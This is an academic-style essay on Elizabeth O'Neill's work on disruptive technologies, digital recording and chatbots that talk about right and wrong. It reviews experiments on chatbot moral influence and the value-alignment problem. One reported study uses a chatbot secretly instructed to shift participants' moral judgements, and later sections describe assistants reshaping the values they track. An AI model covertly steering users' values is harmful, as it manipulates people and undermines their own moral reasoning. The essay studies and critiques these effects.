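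Van de Poel's deepest objection is to using ends as the standard at all. O'Neill counts every evaluative attitude a person has as an end, including mistaken ones. He suggests that human capabilities, roughly what people are really able to do and to be, might be a better standard. O'Neill's reply doesn't discuss capabilities. She is right that people have to judge by values they hold, but two careful evaluators with different values can reach opposite verdicts on the same technology. Whole societies therefore face the same difficulty that Flora faced when her own values changed. The method can show that a change serves certain ends better than the old arrangement did, but the change is moral progress only if those ends are good.

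### When there are no settled norms

Prégent argues that even the narrower method for privacy fails for socially disruptive technologies, partly because it is hard to find something to compare them with. Nissenbaum, for example, assessed companies that track web searches by the norms of libraries, where librarians keep readers' searches confidential. Prégent objects that library norms get their authority from the history and purposes of libraries, so they have no clear authority over the web. Prégent adds that evaluators will disagree about which norm should prevail, and concludes that the method can assess disruptive technologies only in retrospect.

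O'Neill's version is less exposed to this, because an evaluator can ask whether web tracking serves people's ends without first deciding whether the web is like a library. But if a technology will change those ends, the evaluator still has to choose between the ends people have now and those they will have later. O'Neill has evaluators use their current ends, so they can judge a change in advance, but people fifty years later may reasonably disagree with their judgement.

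People can also exaggerate how new a technology is. Alexander Mussgnug argues in *Technology as uncharted territory* (2024) that ethicists who treat the moral questions AI raises as new concentrate on inventing principles and neglect the norms that already exist where people use it. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system, for instance, already has rules about consent, confidentiality and second opinions. O'Neill recommends checking such rules first, which is sensible even if they turn out not to be enough.

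### When the concepts change too

Sometimes people can't tell whether a norm applies because a technology has unsettled the concepts in it. In ESDiT's 2023 introductory book, van de Poel and colleagues call this conceptual disruption, which occurs when a technology challenges the meaning of a concept, often by making people deeply uncertain how to classify something. O'Neill did not contribute to the book, but four of her co-authors on the 2022 case studies did.

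One of the book's examples is a robot that looks and acts like a person. People may be unsure whether to classify it as a person or an inert machine. The chapter on social robots, with Sven Nyholm as lead author, covers similar machines. The name of Sony's robot dog, AIBO, has a similar ambiguity, since it stands for "Artificial Intelligence Robot" and also resembles the Japanese word for a pal or partner. A child who kicks an AIBO has mistreated somebody's property if it is only a machine, but the kick may also be cruel if it is something like a companion. To fully answer whether robot dogs disrupt norms against cruelty, an evaluator has to decide what kind of thing they are.

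Lily Frank and Julia Hermann led the writing of the chapter on artificial wombs, which could change people's ideas of motherhood and birth. At present, birth is when a child leaves its mother's body. If a fetus moved from its mother to an artificial womb at five months and left the device at nine, either event could count as its birth. Which one counts could matter a great deal, because many laws and customs treat a newborn differently from a fetus. This complicates O'Neill's example, where the evaluator considers norms about women and children as if everyone will continue to agree on who is a mother and when a child is born.

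One possible response is conceptual engineering, the deliberate revision of concepts for a purpose. The committee that proposed "brain death" did something like this when it considered redefining death and weighed the ethical consequences of the options.

A new concept can itself be moral progress. Tiribelli's example is "sexual harassment", which gave people a way to recognise and describe an injustice that had been hard to explain. But a new concept can also be useful without being justified, as it would be if hospitals redefined death to get more organs. Conceptual engineers therefore need to defend their purposes as well as their definitions, and the book's account of conceptual disruption doesn't provide that defence. Van de Poel and colleagues do recommend drawing on many philosophical traditions, so that Western philosophers don't assume that whatever unsettles their own concepts is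 disruptive for everyone.

### Recording and moral judgement

In *Digital wormholes* (2023), O'Neill compares cameras, microphones and other sensors to tunnels through space and time, because a recording of a person can reappear elsewhere years later. According to the paper's abstract on PhilPeople, people often can't tell when a sensor is on, what it collects, where the data may turn up, or how others could use it against them.

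In *Digital recording and the hazards of unbounded moralized judgment* (2025), O'Neill and her co-authors grant that recordings often have obvious immediate benefits. But they argue that making, storing and sharing recordings on today's scale threatens to radically change how people see and evaluate themselves and others.

O'Neill has also written a post on the subject, which the education writer Stephen Downes summarises. It describes three hazards of recordings: moral judgement without end or limit, damage to a person's reputation, and damage to how people see themselves. These hazards arise because recordings are detailed, easy to obtain, and easy to manipulate.

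Suppose a seventeen-year-old makes a cruel joke at a party. If nobody records it, a few friends may be annoyed and then forget it, or remember it along with many kinder things the joker has done. But an employer who knows nothing else about the joker can watch a recording twenty years later. Norms may have become stricter by then, making a joke most people once tolerated look much worse. The joker can also watch the recording again and again, and may come to see it as a truer picture of who they are than their own memories. In Nissenbaum's terms, the recording has moved information out of the setting whose norms governed it. O'Neill's broader version also covers the effects on friendship and self-respect.

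Judging someone well takes knowledge of the circumstances and of what the person did afterwards, and a short clip usually contains neither. More moral judgement may therefore not be an improvement in morality, even though people are exercising their moral capacities more often. Recording can also have good effects while making judgement worse. For example, a camera may deter a bully even if the people who watch the footage judge others too quickly.

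The post argues that almost everyone has reason to avoid digital recording whenever possible. Downes finds this well argued but thinks the advice comes too late, because someone can attack a person's reputation with little or no recording of them. Downes is right about fabricated images, which don't require the victim to have done anything on camera, but the objection is less convincing for genuine lapses, since nobody can share footage of the joke if nobody filmed it.

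A bigger problem is that individuals have limited control over whether others record them, especially if they can't tell which sensors are on. An agreement among guests not to film at a party would protect the joker better than trying to stay out of every shot. The advice also serves the person being recorded, which is not always good for everyone else. A farmer who mistreats animals has a reason to avoid an activist's hidden camera, but that doesn't show that the activist shouldn't use one.

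## AI systems that talk about right and wrong, and alignment with changing values (2023–2026)

Since 2023, O'Neill has also studied machines that appear to make moral judgments. In May 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, the Dutch Research Council gave her a small grant for a project called "When Computers Join the Moral Conversation". According to Eindhoven University of Technology's *XS grant for Elizabeth O'Neill* (2023), she expects that, if nobody acts, people will routinely meet machines that appear to praise and blame people, say what is right, give orders, scold, and show moral feelings. She thinks these encounters could profoundly influence human values and norms.

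The project ran from September 2023 to August 2024 and aimed to identify the moral roles that computers already play in conversation and make first recommendations about them. O'Neill also wrote a four-page essay, *When Computers Join the Moral Conversation* (2023), for an anthology by AI100, a long-term study of AI's effects on society. ZEPP's *Elizabeth O'Neill, PhD* describes her plan as a visiting fellow in Munich to classify the "moral conversational tasks" that chatbots perform and recommend which ones they should be permitted to do. In June 2025 she gave a talk, "Artificial moral discourse and the future of human morality", at a conference in Eindhoven. IEAI, a Munich institute for AI ethics, lists the talk in its report on the event.

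The word "appear" matters in her claim because a chatbot that tells someone they should be ashamed may feel no indignation and have no standing to blame anyone. The person may feel ashamed anyway. O'Neill's artificial ethicist, the imagined adviser of her earlier project, would help a person decide what to do, whereas praise and blame usually come afterwards and help a group maintain its norms. If someone tells a chatbot that they skipped a colleague's funeral to watch football, a reproach would help in a small way to maintain the norm they broke, as reproaches from friends and relatives have always done, while reassurance might weaken it.

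The project descriptions present this influence as a possibility to investigate and give no evidence for it. Other researchers have since run experiments on chatbots that argue or advise. These are relevant to the part of O'Neill's claim about statements of right and wrong, but they were not designed to test the effects of praise, blame or scolding.

### Experiments on moral influence

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong rate, on a scale from 1 to 9, how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly. Participants then discussed each of four acts with a chatbot for five minutes. The researchers had secretly instructed it to make people more lenient about acts they had rated above 5 and stricter about acts they had rated below 5. After rating four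 other acts, participants chatted with a second chatbot about neutral topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and was 6.8 about two weeks later, when 47 people answered again. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, although only 26 people contributed to this comparison. These effects are large as measured by Cohen's d, which expresses a difference as a multiple of the typical spread in scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. For leniency, d was about 0.8 at first and 1.1 at follow-up, and for strictness it was about 1.6 and then above 2.

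These numbers probably overestimate the chatbot's lasting influence. Unless someone's first rating was exactly 5, the chatbot pushed it towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer a second time. Teng and colleagues checked for this drift using acts that people had rated but not discussed. Straight after the conversations, only ratings of the discussed acts had changed, which is good evidence of an immediate effect. But by the follow-up, ratings of undiscussed acts that had started above 5 had fallen too, while those of the discussed acts had not changed significantly since the conversation, so some of the lasting leniency would probably have appeared without the chatbot. Thinking about any act for five minutes may also make people's verdicts more moderate, and a comparison with a chat about cats can't rule that out.

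Participants found both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that they didn't notice the manipulation. This is weak evidence, because someone can enjoy a conversation and still realise that the other party is trying to change their mind.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of drift by giving different people chatbots that argued from opposing moral theories. One argued from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they would do, and the other from utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effect on overall well-being. In the first experiment, 124 people answered twenty moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots, assigned at random, before answering again. Two weeks after that, they answered alone again.

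Half of the dilemmas involve a harmful act that would do more good than harm, and half involve a similar act that would not. Comparing a person's answers to the two halves gives separate scores for utilitarian and deontological inclinations. In the standard version of the method, the utilitarian score is the share of acts without a net benefit that the person rejects, minus the share of acts with a net benefit that they reject. The deontological score is the second share divided by one minus the utilitarian score. For example, someone who rejects 90% of the acts without a net benefit and 60% of those with one has a utilitarian score of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and a deontological score of 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.86. If a chatbot persuades them to reject only 40% of the acts with a net benefit, their utilitarian score rises to 0.5, while their deontological score falls only slightly, to 0.8.

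The chatbots moved people in the directions Lyu and colleagues expected. Straight after the discussions, the deontological chatbot's group had higher deontological scores than the other group (d = 0.90), and the utilitarian chatbot's group had higher utilitarian scores (d = 0.98). Two weeks later, these differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73. This is firmer evidence of a lasting effect than the Hong Kong study provides, because both groups had discussed the same cases for the same purpose. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had deeply internalised the arguments. But participants saw the same twenty dilemmas all three times, so some may have remembered their earlier answers, and new dilemmas would have shown whether they had adopted a principle.

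A second experiment, with 274 Americans, compared the two chatbots with no chatbot and then measured support for eleven proposed policies. The deontological chatbot raised people's deontological scores, and people with higher scores were less willing to vote for any of the policies, including abortion freedom, gun restrictions and compulsory vaccination. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people feel they could be guilty of backing a new policy but not of leaving things alone. The utilitarian chatbot had no comparable effect.

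The policy result is the weakest part of the paper. It comes from multiplying the chatbot's effect on the scores by the link between scores and policy views. The study assigned people to chatbots at random, but their deontological scores also varied for other reasons. Religious people, for instance, may both score highly and oppose abortion. This kind of indirect effect can also appear when two groups support a policy equally overall, so it doesn't show that the chatbot changed anyone's vote.

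### Reasons or deference

O'Neill and her co-authors worried in 2022 that people would follow an ethics assistant without understanding why its advice was right. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested a similar concern with everyday dilemmas. In one, a person has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns it would sell for $300 online.

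They first gave 189 people in Britain advice written by an AI, but told some of them that it came from a philosopher. The advice shifted answers by roughly 13 to 15 points on a 100-point scale whether or not it was attributed to a philosopher, even though participants rated the philosopher as more reliable. In the next study, 490 people began by asking a chatbot their own questions. It gave half of them ridiculous answers, in one case recommending interpretive dance and potted plants to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. These participants trusted the chatbot much less, but its later advice about a dilemma influenced them about as much as it influenced the others.

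The last study, with 663 people, varied the reasons given for the advice. All participants received advice to take the selfish option, such as selling the laptop online. One group got sensible reasons, another got the recommendation followed by a neutral description of the dilemma, and a third got absurd reasons involving sentient laptops and fortune-telling squirrels. Advice without reasons moved people about 7 points towards selling online, and advice with sensible reasons was no more persuasive. The absurd advice moved people about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if it does, follow it because the machine recommended it.

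Their conclusion is a little too strong, because the neutral description mentioned the main reason for breaking the promise, which was that the laptop could sell for $300. Some participants may have given this more weight when they read it again. Still, the result counts against a natural answer to the worry about deference, which is that an assistant that explains itself gives users the chance to decide for their own reasons. If explanations make no difference to how far people's judgments shift, many users may not be using that chance.

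### From the laboratory to ordinary use

In all three papers, people were given a moral question and a chatbot's view of it to consider. Most conversations with chatbots are about something else. A chatbot may well have more influence when someone asks it whether to keep a promise than when it expresses a moral opinion in passing while helping with a spreadsheet, but none of the three papers compares the two. O'Neill's prediction covers both cases, while the experiments provide evidence only about direct discussion of a moral question.

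None of these studies measures lasting change in a society's norms. They record individuals' answers, at most about two weeks after a conversation with a chatbot. Moral norms are shared, so a change in them would also affect what people expect of one another and whom they criticise. People could each become slightly more lenient about broken promises and still publicly condemn anyone who broke one. Testing O'Neill's larger claim would require following whole groups for years, such as schools that adopt AI assistants that express different moral views, and observing how their members treat each other.

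### Keeping today's values

If chatbots influence moral views even modestly, a system meant to follow human values may also be changing them, which complicates value alignment. O'Neill's descriptions of the conversation project don't discuss alignment, but arguments by others bear on a designer's options. The designer could build in the values people hold now, have the system follow their values as they change, or aim at better values than people currently have.

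The simplest course is to build today's values into machines. In *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, Kenward and Sinclair (2021) explain that companies will be drawn to this because people tend to prefer machines whose moral judgements match their own. Kenward and Sinclair fear that this will "calcify" existing norms. Moral progress has usually come from a minority persuading the majority through argument, example and sometimes self-sacrifice. Such a minority will find it harder to reach people who leave moral decisions to a machine that reflects majority opinion. The machine's approval can also soothe people who, for example, claim to care about the climate but would rather not change how they live.

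They compare moral machines with the law, where old rules can outlast their purpose. Some English employment law still reflects a time when employers were "masters" and workers "servants", partly because newer rules were built on the older ones. Calcification might look like an assistant that was fixed to the majority American view of premarital sex in the early 1970s and still expressed disapproval in the 2010s, when most Americans saw nothing wrong with it.

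Fixed values would also serve individuals badly. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, point out that a person's values can shift gradually, or suddenly after an event such as watching the video of George Floyd's murder. Users could update their settings, but they might not notice that their values had changed until they had acted on outdated advice. Liu and colleagues also doubt that anyone has a stable set of "true" values to enter, since people partly construct their values in response to their situation.

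The comparison with law is limited because a company can retrain a model much faster than a parliament can rewrite employment law. Calcification is therefore a serious danger mainly if nobody updates the system, or if the updates are based only on opinions that the system has helped to preserve.

### Following values as they change

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed AI systems that keep learning what people want. Van de Poel criticised proposals of this kind in a talk in March 2026. According to the abstract in Utrecht University's *Opportunities and Limits of Artificial Moral Agents*, he thinks that tracking people's values or preferences in real time is not enough to solve the alignment problem. The abstract doesn't include his argument, so it is not evidence that he considers tracking circular.

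Liu and colleagues come closer to that objection. They describe an adviser that learns from which suggestions a user accepts. People tend to accept advice that fits their beliefs, so the adviser offers more of it and over time may do little except confirm the user's outlook, including any prejudices. Thirteen experts interviewed by Franziska Poszler also named feedback loops among the risks. Poszler presented these findings in the same conference session as O'Neill's 2025 talk.

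The same reasoning can also apply to a whole society, though Liu and colleagues don't work it out in this form. Suppose 60% of people hold some norm. An assistant that tracks majority opinion voices the norm, and each year it persuades a tenth of those who don't yet hold it. The share rises by 4 points to 64% after one year, then to 67.6% after two and about 71% after three. Each new survey makes the assistant look better aligned, even though nobody has found a new moral reason for the norm.

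In this example, a two-point difference at the start, which could be an accident of when someone ran the survey, determines which morality the society ends up with. If 51% hold the norm at the outset, about 83% hold it after ten years. If 49% hold it, the assistant voices the opposite view, and about 83% reject the norm after ten years.

The rate of a tenth a year is invented, and the experiments don't provide a real one. The example also assumes that nobody abandons the norm. If other influences led a tenth of its supporters to drop it each year, the share would fall at first, from 60% to 58% (60 + 4 − 6). The circularity therefore matters more when the assistant has a stronger influence relative to friends, campaigners and events. It would matter most if most people consulted a few similar systems and seldom discussed moral questions with anyone else.

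A designer might try to track the values people would have had without the AI, for example by using people who don't use the assistant as a comparison group. This comparison becomes less reliable as the technology spreads, because non-users talk to users. The designer could instead limit what the assistant says, which makes O'Neill's question about which conversational tasks to permit relevant to alignment. An assistant that supplies facts about factory farming but never scolds anyone for eating chicken would probably feed back less of the majority's opinion. But it would still have to choose which facts to mention, and that choice can favour one side.

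### Aiming at better values

Kenward and Sinclair also consider giving AI systems more progressive values than most people hold, and they object on two grounds. First, such a system would have less legitimacy, because its values would reflect the outlook of whoever chose them, while a system that follows prevailing norms has at least some democratic backing. Second, people often resent those who seem morally superior, especially when they want to do what the advice forbids, and they discount the opinions of outsiders. Kenward and Sinclair predicted that people would react in both ways to a progressive machine.

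The newer experiments make the psychological objection less convincing. People changed their views as much on an AI's advice as on a philosopher's, and the Hong Kong chatbot made some people stricter. But these chatbots mostly discussed other people's conduct or hypothetical choices. Users might well resist, as Kenward and Sinclair expected, if a machine told them to give up their own holiday flights. If they didn't resist, the legitimacy objection would become more pressing, because a small group's moral opinions would spread easily.

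Someone also has to judge what counts as an improvement. Liu and colleagues recall the ancient sceptical problem that people can tell good moral advice from bad only if they already know what good advice is, in which case they hardly need an adviser. This overstates the difficulty for ordinary advice, since people can recognise a good argument they would never have thought of. The problem is much more serious when the advice is to change the basic values by which they assess arguments.

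Kenward and Sinclair count a change in values as progress if it changes behaviour in ways that make catastrophic, large-scale suffering substantially less likely, without a corresponding increase in human rights violations. They intend this only as a sufficient condition for progress, and they say that it doesn't yield a set of values to program. Many people with different moral views could accept this standard, and it would favour norms that made environmental collapse less likely. But applying it requires forecasts, and people who agree on the standard may disagree about whether a norm against flying, for instance, would reduce the danger enough to count. It also doesn't settle most of the questions people might bring to a chatbot, such as whether to keep a promise.

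O'Neill's method for evaluating technologies could be adapted to this problem. Evaluators would judge an assistant's influence by the ends that people shared before it arrived, so the assistant could not create the approval it later received. This would avoid the circularity, but it would give people's earlier ends authority over their later ones. Van de Poel's charge of conservatism would be harder to answer, because someone who had changed their mind for good reasons would still have to satisfy their old standards.
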